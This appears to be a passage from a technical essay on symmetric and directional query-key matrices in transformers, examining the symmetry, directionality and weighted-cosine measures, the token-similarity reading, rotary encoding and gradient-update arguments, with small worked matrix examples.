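# Symmetric and directional query-key matrices in bidirectional and causal transformers

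## Query-key matrices, attention masks and the token-similarity reading

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and repeatedly mixes them in attention heads. Each head has a learned query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one vector draws on another. In language models that generate text, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it. In BERT, a model used mainly for analysing text, and in most image transformers, every part of the input can draw on every other part.

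*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, ICML 2025) reported that bidirectional models have query-key matrices closer to symmetric, while causal models have directional matrices in which a few columns are much larger than the rest. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) decomposed the same kind of matrix in image models and found that early layers tend to favour similar tokens, while late layers in many models tend to favour dissimilar ones. A common account of image transformers holds that a head picks out tokens similar to the one it is updating. Similarity is symmetric, because if x resembles y then y resembles x, so an asymmetric matrix looks at first like evidence against any such account of language models.

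### From token vectors to attention weights

A transformer takes tokens as input. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, mapped each patch to a vector, and added a learned vector for its position. The rest of their network, the vision transformer, processes patches the way a language model processes words. A token vector has d entries (768 in the base-size vision transformer). Each layer updates it, so deep in the network it also carries information about the token's surroundings.

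An attention head multiplies each token vector by two learned weight matrices. The query weights W_q turn the vector x of the receiving token into a query, q = W_qᵀx. The key weights W_k turn the vector y of a possible source into a key, k = W_kᵀy. Both are shorter vectors, with d_h entries. The raw score of the pair is the dot product of query and key, and multiplying it out gives

q · k = (W_qᵀx)ᵀ(W_kᵀy) = xᵀW_qW_kᵀy = xᵀMy, where M = W_qW_kᵀ.

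M is the query-key matrix. The score depends on W_q and W_k only through this product, and many different pairs of W_q and W_k yield the same M, which is a good reason to study M rather than its factors. Saponati and colleagues describe M as defining a bilinear form, a function that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and is linear in each of them. The ordinary dot product is the special case in which M is the identity matrix. Unlike the dot product, a general M may give x and y a different score from y and x, and it may give a token a negative score with itself.

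M also has a much lower rank than its size allows. The base-size vision transformer splits its 768 dimensions among 12 heads per layer, so d_h is 64. Each head's M is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, and the head's attention scores depend on at most 64 independent directions on the query side and 64 on the key side.

Some models add a constant vector, called a bias, to the queries and keys. Pan and colleagues leave the biases out because they do not depend on the input, and Saponati and colleagues drop them for simplicity. Omitting them can matter, because the score with biases includes a term that depends only on the key token. This term can raise one token's score for every query, but it does not appear in M.

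To turn scores into attention weights, the head divides them by √d_h and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total for that query:

weight of x on yⱼ = exp(xᵀMyⱼ/√d_h) / Σₖ exp(xᵀMyₖ/√d_h).

For each query, the weights are positive and add up to 1, and a higher raw score always means a higher weight. The head then takes a weighted sum of "values", a third learned projection of the tokens, and the layer adds the result to the receiving token's vector.

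A layer runs several heads, each with its own M and softmax. The sum of the query-key matrices of all the heads in a layer is called the layer-sum matrix here, and it equals the product of the layer's full query and key weights. Saponati and colleagues compute their symmetry and direction scores on this sum. No head computes with it, since each head applies its softmax before the layer combines the outputs.

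### A two-token example

Take two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and a head whose query weights have the rows (0, 2) and (2, 1), while its key weights are the identity matrix. Then M has the rows (0, 2) and (2, 1) as well, and it is symmetric even though the query and key weights differ. Token a has the query (0, 2) and token b the query (2, 1); the keys are the token vectors themselves. Leaving out the division by √d_h, the head produces these numbers:

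| Query token | Raw score for a | Raw score for b | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The raw score between a and b is 2 in both directions. The attention weights differ because softmax normalises each row separately. In the first row, the other score is 0, so the score of 2 receives 88% of the weight. In the second row, the other score is 1, so the score of 2 receives 73%. A symmetric M therefore guarantees equal raw scores but not equal attention weights, and an asymmetric attention map does not imply that M is asymmetric.

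The example also shows that a symmetric query-key matrix need not favor similar vectors. The vectors a and b are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, yet each gives most of its attention weight to the other.

### Masks and training objectives

A mask determines which scores reach the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a translation model with both bidirectional and causal attention. Every position in the encoder can attend to every other, while a position in the decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The decoder sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. Later models often keep only the encoder or the decoder. Bidirectional encoders, such as BERT and vision transformers, let every position attend to every other, and causal decoders,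 such as the GPT models, mask later positions in every layer.

Suppose the head in the example belongs to a causal decoder and a comes before b. Token a can then attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. Token b comes last, so its weights remain 0.73 on a and 0.27 on itself. The score of 2 for a attending to b has no effect on the output, so it contributes no gradient during training.

For any two positions in a causal model, the later token queries the earlier one, and the reverse score is never used. A bidirectional encoder uses both scores. This difference is an intuitive reason to expect causal training to leave M asymmetric, but it does not prove that it will. The head applies the same M to all pairs in all texts, so a sentence with the same two words in the opposite order would use the other score. A causal mask therefore removes one possible pressure towards symmetry, but M could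 still be symmetric.

Masks usually come together with a training objective, and it helps to keep the two apart. Causal decoders learn by next-token prediction. For a text with tokens t₁ to t_N, training minimises

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. Here the mask is a necessity, since without it the answer would be among the inputs.

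BERT and its relatives learn by masked-token training. The procedure hides a set H of tokens and minimises

−Σ over i in H of log p(tᵢ | all tⱼ with j not in H),

so that the model fills each gap from the visible tokens on both sides. (The "mask" in this name covers up parts of the input and has nothing to do with the causal mask on the scores.) The image version hides patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment and reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. That was 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than pre-training on labelled images.

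Their main models were trained on labelled images. They added an extra vector, the class token, to the sequence of patches, and a small classifier predicts the label of the whole image from that token's final state. This training does not involve predicting one patch from another. A vision transformer trained as a classifier therefore has bidirectional attention without a bidirectional prediction task, so tokens predicting each other cannot explain any symmetry in its query-key matrices. Comparing BERT with GPT cannot isolate the cause in the same way, because the two models differ in both attention mask and training objective.

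### Where the token-similarity reading comes from

The token-similarity reading is that a head attends to tokens whose representations resemble the query token's. For the query-key matrix M, this means that xᵀMy tends to be large when y points in much the same direction as x. If M were a positive multiple of the identity, the reading would be correct except that xᵀMy would also depend on the lengths of the vectors.

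The token-similarity reading is appealing partly because of how people describe attention. The appendix to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* describes attention weights as based on the "pairwise similarity" of two elements and their query and key representations. A dot product loosely measures how well a query and a key line up, but the head computes the query and the key with different projections. In the example above, a and b are perpendicular, but the query of a, (0, 2), is parallel to the key of b, (0, 1). Similarity between queries and keys amounts to similarity between tokens only if M has the right form, which depends on the trained weights.

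Mehrani and Tsotsos gave the fullest argument for the token-similarity reading in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023). They treat the dot product as a measure of how similar two tokens are. In their account, softmax converts these similarities into weights, and the weighted sum shifts each token's representation towards those of the tokens most compatible with it, producing groups of tokens with similar representations. They identify this with perceptual grouping, the tendency described by the Gestalt psychologists to see separate elements as wholes when they share a colour or a shape. They also compare each layer to a single pass of relaxation labelling, an older computer-vision procedure that revises the interpretation of each element based on its neighbours. The first step is the weak point, because it takes similarity between queries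 and keys to be similarity between tokens without an argument about M.

Their experiment gives the conclusion some independent support. Mehrani and Tsotsos generated 1,800 images, each with four rows of small figures from two groups that differed in a single feature, such as hue, shape, size or orientation. For each output channel of each attention module, they computed |A₁ − A₂|/(A₁ + A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs over the figures of each group. The index is 0 if a channel does not separate the groups. In a base-size vision transformer, its mean was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Most layers of the other models they examined also scored distinctly above zero.

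It is hard to infer from this index which tokens attend to which, because an attention module outputs a mixture of values that already carry information about colour and shape. A head in which every token attended only to itself would still separate red figures from green ones. Mehrani and Tsotsos also found that the contrast between figures and background fell steeply with depth in the base-size model. They interpret this as a mixing of figure and background tokens, which grouping by similarity ought to keep apart.

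Attention maps, which show how much weight a head puts on each part of an image, provide a second line of support. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their model attends to regions relevant to the classification. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, produced much sharper maps with DINO, a method that needs no labels. DINO trains one network to match the output of a second network on different crops of the same image. The second network's weights are a running average of the first network's past weights. The maps from some heads in the last layer traced the outlines of objects.

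To measure the effect, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that made up 60% of a head's attention and compared the resulting shape with hand-drawn object masks from the PASCAL VOC12 benchmark. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the area two shapes share as a percentage of the area they cover together. The small DINO model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9. The same architecture scored 27.3 after training with labels, only slightly above the 22.0 it scored with random weights. So the outlines depend heavily on the training method.

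These maps are also limited as evidence for the token-similarity reading because their query is the class token, which does not correspond to any patch. They show that the class token attends to the patches of a dog, but not that a patch on the dog's ear attends to the rest of the dog.

*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) relies on the observation that, in self-supervised vision transformers, the patches with the highest affinity to a given patch are likely to lie on the same object. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that patches of one object develop highly similar representations, and that the strength of this pattern predicts how readily people group the same regions. This is good evidence that representations become similar within objects, but it doesn't show how.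 Two patches of a dog could also become similar because both collect the same information from the grass around it.

Pan and colleagues contrast the token-similarity reading with a rival idea they call contextualization. In contextualization, a token gains more from tokens unlike itself, such as the background or other objects, because these supply context that its own patch lacks. They took the idea partly from work on language, where a word's vector comes to reflect the sentence around it, and they say that earlier studies of image models had largely ignored it.

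### The question for language models

Similarity is symmetric, so a head that scores token pairs purely by similarity needs a symmetric query-key matrix M. If bidirectional encoders have symmetric matrices and causal decoders do not, then heads in causal decoders must use something other than similarity alone. This appears to count against the token-similarity reading for language models, but it may not be enough to reject it.

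The argument holds for a head that measures only similarity, but real heads may measure other things too. An asymmetric matrix can still give its highest scores to similar tokens, for example when it combines a strong preference for similarity with a weaker directional effect. Symmetry does not establish the token-similarity reading for encoders either, as the symmetric matrix in the two-token example shows. The contrast that Saponati and colleagues report concerns layer-sum matrices, and a layer whose sum is asymmetric can still contain individual heads that match similar tokens.

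## What the measures of symmetry, direction and similarity capture

The two main papers use three numbers to describe a query-key matrix M. Saponati and colleagues compute a symmetry score s and a directionality score d, while Pan and colleagues compute the weighted singular-vector cosine, which is a weighted average of cosines. Small examples show that none of these numbers is a reliable guide to the others. Below, n is the number of entries in a token vector, since d already denotes the directionality score.

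### The symmetry score

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. If two tokens trade places as query and key, the contribution of S to the raw score stays the same and the contribution of A changes sign. The symmetry score compares the sizes of the two parts. It measures size by the squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖², which is the sum of the squares of all the entries and equals Tr(MMᵀ), where the trace Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. Multiplying out the definitions of S and A gives

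‖S‖² = ½(‖M‖² + Tr(M²)) and ‖A‖² = ½(‖M‖² − Tr(M²)).

The sum of these two lines is ‖M‖², so the two parts divide the squared norm between them. Their difference is Tr(M²), and therefore

s = (‖S‖² − ‖A‖²)/‖M‖² = Tr(M²)/‖M‖².

The score s is 1 for a symmetric matrix, where A = 0, and −1 for a skew-symmetric matrix, where S = 0. The symmetric part accounts for (1 + s)/2 of the matrix's squared norm, so a score of 0.5 means that it accounts for three quarters.

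The score s also equals the correlation between the raw attention scores in the two directions, xᵀMy and yᵀMx, when x and y are independent random tokens whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of the two raw scores then has average Tr(M²) and each raw score has variance ‖M‖², so their correlation is Tr(M²)/‖M‖².

Saponati and colleagues print a slightly different formula in their preprint of February 2025. It has an extra factor of 2,

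s = 2(‖S‖² − ‖A‖²)/‖M‖² = 2Tr(M²)/‖M‖²,

although they give the range as −1 to 1 and say that a fully symmetric matrix scores 1. The two statements are incompatible. For the n × n identity matrix, Tr(M²) and ‖M‖² are both n, so the printed formula gives 2. The slip is in their proof of the range. They start correctly from the fact that ‖S‖² cannot exceed ‖M‖², but conclude that Tr(M²) is at most half of ‖M‖². The inequality actually allows Tr(M²) to be as large as ‖M‖², and the identity matrix reaches that limit.

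Either formula could have produced the published medians for language models, which run from 0.00 to 0.77. The stated range makes the formula without the factor more likely. If the printed formula is right, every published score is twice the correlation described above, and 0.77 would mean a correlation of about 0.39. Comparisons between models would not change, since the factor doubles every score.

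In the same proof, Saponati and colleagues make a second slip when they put the score of a large matrix with independent random entries at 8/n. The correct value is 1/n, or 2/n with the extra factor, because only the n diagonal entries contribute to the average of Tr(M²), while all n² entries contribute to ‖M‖². The remaining factor of 4 comes from leaving out the halves in the definitions of S and A. For n = 768, 8/n is 0.010 and 1/n is 0.001, so an untrained matrix scores close to 0 either way.

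### Singular modes and the weighted cosine

Pan and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors uᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are positive strengths. Each triple of uᵢ, σᵢ and vᵢ is a singular mode. The raw score splits up in the same way:

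xᵀMy = Σᵢ σᵢ(x · uᵢ)(y · vᵢ).

A mode contributes a large positive amount when the query token points along uᵢ and the key token along vᵢ, and just as much when they point along −uᵢ and −vᵢ. If uᵢ stood for "wheel" and vᵢ for "car body", for example, this mode would send attention from wheels to car bodies.

Whether a mode favours similar tokens depends on the angle between its two vectors. Their cosine, uᵢ · vᵢ, is 1 if the mode matches a direction with itself, 0 if it links perpendicular directions, and −1 if it links opposite ones. Pan and colleagues average these cosines, weighting each by its singular value on the assumption that stronger modes influence the attention score more:

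weighted cosine = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ · vᵢ)/Σᵢ σᵢ.

There is a shorter way to write this. The trace of uᵢvᵢᵀ is uᵢ · vᵢ, so the numerator is the trace of the whole sum, which is M:

weighted cosine = Tr(M)/Σᵢ σᵢ.

The symmetry score s contains the trace of M², whereas the weighted cosine contains the trace of M. Replacing M by −M leaves s unchanged, because the minus signs cancel in the square, but reverses the sign of the weighted cosine. A head that attracts similar tokens therefore has the same symmetry score as one that repels them equally strongly.

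For the random tokens used above, a token's score with itself, xᵀMx, averages Tr(M), while its score with an independent token averages 0. A positive weighted cosine therefore means that tokens, on average over all directions, score higher with themselves than with unrelated tokens. The skew-symmetric part A adds nothing to any self-score, because xᵀAx is always 0. It can only make the weighted cosine smaller, by adding to the singular values in the denominator.

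Even a head with a weighted cosine of 1 measures token similarity only in a restricted sense, because it matches tokens on a few features. A cosine of 1 requires uᵢ = vᵢ in every mode, but a head in the base-size vision transformer has at most 64 modes in a 768-dimensional space. Two tokens that agree in those 64 directions and differ everywhere else still get a high score. For random tokens, the correlation between the head's score and the ordinary dot product x · y is Tr(M)/(‖M‖√n), which cannot exceed √(64/768) = 0.29.

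### Small matrices

The table gives both measures for matrices small enough to check by hand. Tokens a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) are the perpendicular pair from the earlier two-token example, and the last row contains that example's matrix.

| Matrix | Rows | s | Weighted cosine | Effect on raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Similar tokens score high |
| Minus the identity | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | Similar tokens score low, opposite tokens high |
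| diag(1, −1) | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | Agreement in the first entry raises the score, agreement in the second lowers it |
| Two-way link | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | a scores high on b, and b on a |
| One-way link uvᵀ, u = a, v = b | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | a scores high on b; b scores 0 on a |
| Skew-symmetric | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | a scores 1 on b; b scores −1 on a |
| Identity plus skew-symmetric | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | A token scores highest on keys 45° to one side of it |
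| Two-token example | (0, 2), (2, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | Mostly links a and b; b also scores 1 on itself |

Five of the eight matrices are perfectly symmetric, and their weighted cosines cover the whole range from −1 to 1. A symmetric matrix can favour similar tokens, repel them, or favour them along some directions and repel them along others. *The self hating attention head* describes what may be a real case of repulsion in GPT-2, a head in which tokens avoid attending to themselves. Averaging out the position vectors or the preceding attention layer had almost no effect on this behaviour, while the token embeddings and the first feed-forward block mattered. The suppression therefore seems to come from the tokens' content, as it would if M gave them negative self-scores.

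The two-way link and diag(1, −1) are the same matrix in different coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45° turns a mutual link between a and b into attraction along (1, 1) and repulsion along (1, −1). The decomposition isn't unique because the two singular values are equal. One choice of modes has cosines 1 and −1, and another has 0 and 0. The trace formula guarantees that the weighted average is 0 for both.

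This makes a weighted cosine near 0 harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues take a low value to mean that tokens attend to dissimilar tokens, and a value of 0 to mean that they attend to orthogonal ones, which is correct for a single mode. The average for a whole head could also be near 0 because attracting and repelling modes cancel out, or because the head has no structure, since the average for an untrained head with random weights is normally within about 0.01 of 0. The distribution of the individual cosines, which they plot for a base-size vision transformer, helps to distinguish cancellation from links between orthogonal directions.

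The one-way link shows a similar limit for s. A matrix that only sends attention from a to b scores 0. For any single mode with unit vectors u and v, s is (u · v)², which is never negative. The one-way link is half symmetric and half skew-symmetric, and the halves cancel in one direction and add up in the other. A matrix scores −1 only if its scores in the two directions are equal in size and opposite in sign. A causal decoder full of one-way links would therefore have s near 0, as would a decoder with random matrices.

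The row for the identity plus a skew-symmetric matrix matters most for the argument that asymmetry counts against token similarity. Its symmetry score s is 0, yet every token scores higher with itself than with a random token, and its weighted cosine is 0.71. Strengthening the skew-symmetric part until the weighted cosine falls to 0.5 lowers s to −0.5. A matrix can therefore have a low or even negative symmetry score and still clearly favor similar tokens. One measure determines the other only at extreme values. If s is −1, the weighted cosine must be 0, and if the weighted cosine is 1 or −1, s must be 1.

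### The directionality score

Because s does not distinguish learned direction from randomness, Saponati and colleagues add a second score based on unusually large rows and columns of M. Column k of M multiplies entry k of the key token, and row k multiplies entry k of the query token. If column k is much larger than the others, entry k of a key token has an outsized influence on the attention scores that token receives.

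To compute the score, take the length (the square root of the sum of squares) of every column, and find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these lengths. Add up the lengths of all columns that exceed μ + γσ, where γ sets how extreme a column must be to count as an outlier. Call this total C. Do the same for the rows, with their own mean and standard deviation, and call the total R. Then

d = (R − C)/(R + C),

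with d = 0 if there are no outliers of either kind. The score is negative when columns dominate and positive when rows do, so a model with "higher directionality" in the text of Saponati and colleagues is usually one with a more negative d.

The preprint gives no value for γ, and the choice can change d. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere has column lengths of 2, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Its row lengths are all 1, so no row is an outlier. With γ = 1, the column threshold is 1.37, which the first column exceeds, so d = −1. With γ = 2, the threshold is 2.23, which no column exceeds, so d = 0.

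In larger matrices the effect is mainly noise. If 768 column lengths followed a normal distribution, about 17 of them would lie more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, but only about one would lie more than 3 above. At γ = 3, a random matrix could easily have one outlying column and no outlying row, and so score −1 by chance. Saponati and colleagues prove that R and C are equal on average in a random matrix, but individual matrices can still score far from 0. When there are no outlying rows, the score is −1 whether one column is just above the threshold or fifty are far above it.

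Symmetric matrices always have d = 0, because each row is as long as the matching column. The same is true of skew-symmetric matrices, so d does not measure direction in the sense of A. The one-way link in the table is the simplest directional matrix, but its s, d and weighted cosine are all 0. Its d is 0 because it has one long row and one long column of equal length. The score d detects differences in concentration. In a single mode σuvᵀ, the row lengths are proportional to the absolute values of the entries of u, and the column lengths to those of v. Columns dominate when v is concentrated in a few entries and u is spread over many.

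Concentration in a few entries depends on the choice of coordinates. Turning the coordinate system by a rotation Q changes the token vectors to Qx and the matrix to QMQᵀ, and leaves every raw score as it was. It also leaves Tr(M), Tr(M²), ‖M‖² and the singular values unchanged, and with them s and the weighted cosine. The directionality score has no such protection. Take the 4 × 4 matrix with ones in the first column again, and apply the rotation

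Q = ½ × the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

The resulting matrix has ones in the first row and zeros elsewhere. With γ = 1, d changes from −1 to 1, while s stays at 0.25 and the weighted cosine at 0.5. The head computes the same attention as before, but its matrix has gone from complete column dominance to complete row dominance.

The coordinates of a trained model are not entirely arbitrary, however. Normalisation layers multiply each entry of a token by its own gain, and the AdamW optimiser, which Saponati and colleagues use in their training runs, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Both treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so large columns can be a result of training. They are evidence about how a model stores information along its axes, but they don't show which tokens attend to which.

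### What the query-key matrix leaves out

All three measures are ratios, and multiplying M by 10 changes none of them. This scaling does change the attention, because larger scores make the softmax output more uneven. A head that spreads its attention almost equally and a head that attends to a single token can therefore have identical values of s, d and the weighted cosine.

The biases are also missing. With a query bias b_q and a key bias b_k, the full score is

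(W_qᵀx + b_q) · (W_kᵀy + b_k) = xᵀMy + xᵀW_qb_k + b_qᵀW_kᵀy + b_q · b_k.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key that x can attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The third term remains. If it is large, most queries will attend to the same few tokens, even in a head whose M is the identity.

Layer normalisation changes the vectors that M multiplies. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies entry k by a learned gain. GPT-2 and the vision transformer apply it just before attention. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the head uses GMG instead of M to compare the normalised tokens. GMG is symmetric whenever M is, but intermediate scores can shift a lot. For the identity plus skew-symmetric matrix in the table, a gain of 3 on the first entry and 1 on the second turns the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) into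 (9, 3) and (−3, 1). The symmetry score rises from 0 to 0.64 and the weighted cosine from 0.71 to 0.86.

Subtracting the mean also makes the entries of a normalised token add up to 0, so the token has no component along (1, 1, …, 1). The part of GMG that acts along this direction cannot affect a raw score between normalised tokens, but it still counts in all three measures. Saponati and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their definition of a transformer.

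More generally, s and the weighted cosine treat every direction in the token space as equally important, and real tokens do not fill that space evenly. Suppose a model uses diag(1, −1), with a weighted cosine of 0, on tokens that differ almost entirely in their first entry. In practice this head favours similar tokens. On tokens that differ mainly in the second entry, the same head repels them. If the tokens have mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the average self-score is Tr(MΣ) rather than Tr(M), and the correlation between the two directions of attention is

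Tr(MΣMΣ)/Tr(MΣMᵀΣ).

This reduces to s when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Weighting by singular values has the same weakness, because a mode with a large singular value has little influence if few tokens point along its singular vectors. Measuring attention on real inputs avoids the problem, and Pan and colleagues did this for images alongside their analysis of the weights.

### Rotary position encoding

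BERT, GPT-2 and the original vision transformer add position vectors to the tokens, so M acts on position and content together. A head in these models could have a high weighted cosine because it matches neighbouring positions rather than related words. Many newer language models, including LLAMA and Mistral, use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys instead of changing the token vectors, so a single matrix M no longer determines the scores.

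The method divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats every pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it rotates pair m by the angle iθₘ, where each pair has its own speed θₘ. Let Rᵢ be the matrix that performs all these rotations at position i. A query q at position i and a key k at position j then have the score

(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = qᵀRᵢᵀRⱼk = qᵀRⱼ₋ᵢk = xᵀ(W_qRⱼ₋ᵢW_kᵀ)y.

The middle step works because turning back by i steps and forward by j steps is the same as turning by j − i steps. The effective matrix W_qRⱼ₋ᵢW_kᵀ therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, and it equals M = W_qW_kᵀ only when j = i. Strictly speaking, M describes only how each token attends to itself in a causal decoder with rotary encoding.

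The simplest case has a single pair, with query and key weights equal to the identity and a speed of 1 radian per position. The effective matrix at distance t is then a rotation by t radians, with s = cos 2t and a weighted cosine of cos t:

| Distance between tokens | s | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −0.99 |

An analysis of M alone would call this head a perfect similarity matcher. Three positions away, it almost perfectly repels similar tokens.

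Real heads have many pairs with very different speeds. In the original design, the speeds in a head with 128-entry queries range from 1 radian per position to about 0.0001. Over a distance of 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.12 radians, so its weighted cosine would still be 0.99. M is therefore a reasonable guide to a head only if the head relies on its slow pairs. M alone doesn't show which pairs a head relies on, because different choices of W_q and W_k with the same product can behave differently once the rotation is applied between them.

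Rotary encoding also separates two kinds of symmetry that are equivalent without it. In the one-pair example, the raw score of the token at position i for the token at position j always equals the reverse score, whatever their distance. But exchanging the words at the two positions usually changes the score, and the negative values of s in the table reflect this asymmetry. A causal decoder uses only one of the two scores between a pair of positions, so only exchanging the words makes an observable difference in such a model.

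Computing s from M therefore means something different for GPT-2 than for LLAMA. This difference does not correspond exactly to the type of attention mask, since ModernBERT, a bidirectional encoder from 2024, also uses rotary encoding.

### Adding up the heads of a layer

Saponati and colleagues compute symmetry s and direction d for each layer from the sum of its heads' query-key matrices, M₁ + M₂ + … + M_H, and report the medians over a model's layers. They justify the sum by describing the heads as independent projections whose results the layer adds together. But even without a separate softmax for each head, the heads' raw attention scores would multiply different values, so adding the scores first would give a different result.

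The sum can be symmetric when no head is. Let one head contain the one-way link uvᵀ, with u perpendicular to v, and another head the reverse link vuᵀ. In a language model, the first might let verbs attend to their subjects and the second let subjects attend to their verbs. Each head has s = 0, but the sum uvᵀ + vuᵀ is the two-way link from the table, with s = 1. The general formula shows where this comes from:

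Tr((M₁ + … + M_H)²) = Σₕ Tr(Mₕ²) + Σ over g ≠ h of Tr(M_gMₕ).

The terms in the second sum compare different heads, and they can be large even when every term in the first sum is 0.

The matrices of two heads can also cancel if one head matches tokens along some set of directions and the other repels them equally strongly along the same directions.

For language models, dilution may be the more serious problem. A layer might have 12 equally large heads that act on unrelated directions, where one head is perfectly symmetric and matches similar tokens while the other 11 contain only one-way links. The cross terms then vanish, and the layer-sum matrix has s = 1/12, or about 0.08. With 32 heads, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLAMA 2, one such head would give 0.03. Unequal head sizes can lower the score further. If the symmetric head is summed with a single one-way head that has ten times its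 Frobenius norm, the score is only 0.01. A layer with a score near 0 can therefore still contain a few heads that match similar tokens, as the token-similarity reading describes.

Pan and colleagues compute their cosines for each head separately. The symmetry score can also be calculated for each head with little computation, because Tr(Mₕ²) equals the trace of (W_kᵀW_q)² for that head's weights. With 64-entry queries, W_kᵀW_q is a 64 × 64 matrix, so calculating this trace doesn't require a 768 × 768 matrix.

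## Mathematical arguments from the training objective

Saponati and colleagues explain the contrast between encoders and decoders by working out what one training step adds to the query-key matrix M. They derive two theorems from this, that bidirectional training makes M more symmetric and that causal training makes a few of its columns large. The argument for symmetry has gaps, but much of it holds under weaker assumptions. The argument for large columns in their February 2025 preprint does not work.

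### The update from one pair of tokens

Take a position i where the model makes a prediction. Backpropagation, the procedure that traces errors back through a network, supplies a vector δᵢ that describes how small changes in the head's output at this position would affect the log-probability of the correct token. If the attention weight αᵢⱼ of i on j rises by a small amount ε, the log-probability changes by ε times

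βᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ,

where δᵢ already includes the value weights. A positive βᵢⱼ means that position i would predict better if it drew more on token j.

Saponati and colleagues then replace the attention weight by the raw score, αᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ. The derivative of the score with respect to M is the outer product xᵢxⱼᵀ, the matrix of all products of an entry of xᵢ with an entry of xⱼ. Summing over predictions and context tokens gives the update

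ΔM ∝ Σᵢ Σ over j in Cᵢ of βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼᵀ,

where Cᵢ is the set of tokens available for prediction i.

Each term is a single mode that responds to xᵢ in the query and xⱼ in the key. If βᵢⱼ is positive, the term raises the score of i for j, and raises the score of j for i by cos²θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It therefore raises only the score of i for j when the tokens are perpendicular, but raises both scores almost equally when they are very similar, even under a causal mask.

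### Three tokens under both objectives

Suppose a text has three tokens, a, b and c, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Each outer product then fills one cell of the matrix, in the query token's row and the context token's column, so the update is a table of the β values.

| Training | Rows of the update | s |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional, every β equal to 1 | (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
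| Bidirectional, unequal β | (0, 3, 1), (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Masked-token training with only b hidden, β equal to 1 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Causal, every β equal to 1 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Causal, on the text a b c and the text c b a | (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The first and fourth rows show the contrast Saponati and colleagues draw between bidirectional training, which fills both cells of each pair, and causal training, which fills one. A real decoder also lets each token attend to itself, which adds cells on the diagonal. If these also have β = 1, the score of the causal update rises to 2/(N + 1) for N tokens, which is 0.5 for three tokens but close to 0 for a long text.

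The causal update shows no column dominance. Its column lengths are 1.41, 1 and 0, and its row lengths are the same three values in reverse, so the directionality score d is 0 for any threshold. The first token has a long column because both other tokens use it as context, and the last token has a long row because it uses both others as context.

The trace, which determines the sign of the weighted singular-vector cosine, behaves differently from s. Each pair contributes βᵢⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) to the trace of the update, and the dot product is the same whichever vector is on the query side. If the tokens that help with a prediction tend to resemble the query token, training under either mask therefore pushes M towards favouring similar tokens. In the table, the helpful tokens are perpendicular to the query token, so the trace is 0 in every row.

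### What the derivation leaves out of the attention head

Putting the softmax back changes the coefficients but keeps the sum of outer products. Leaving out the factor √d_h, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼᵀ becomes

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ(βᵢⱼ − β̄ᵢ), where β̄ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖβᵢₖ.

The score of i for j now rises only if j is more useful than the average token that i already attends to, and the coefficients cᵢⱼ add up to 0 for each query i. Equal β values no longer guarantee a symmetric update, because cᵢⱼ also contains the attention weight, which can differ between the two directions.

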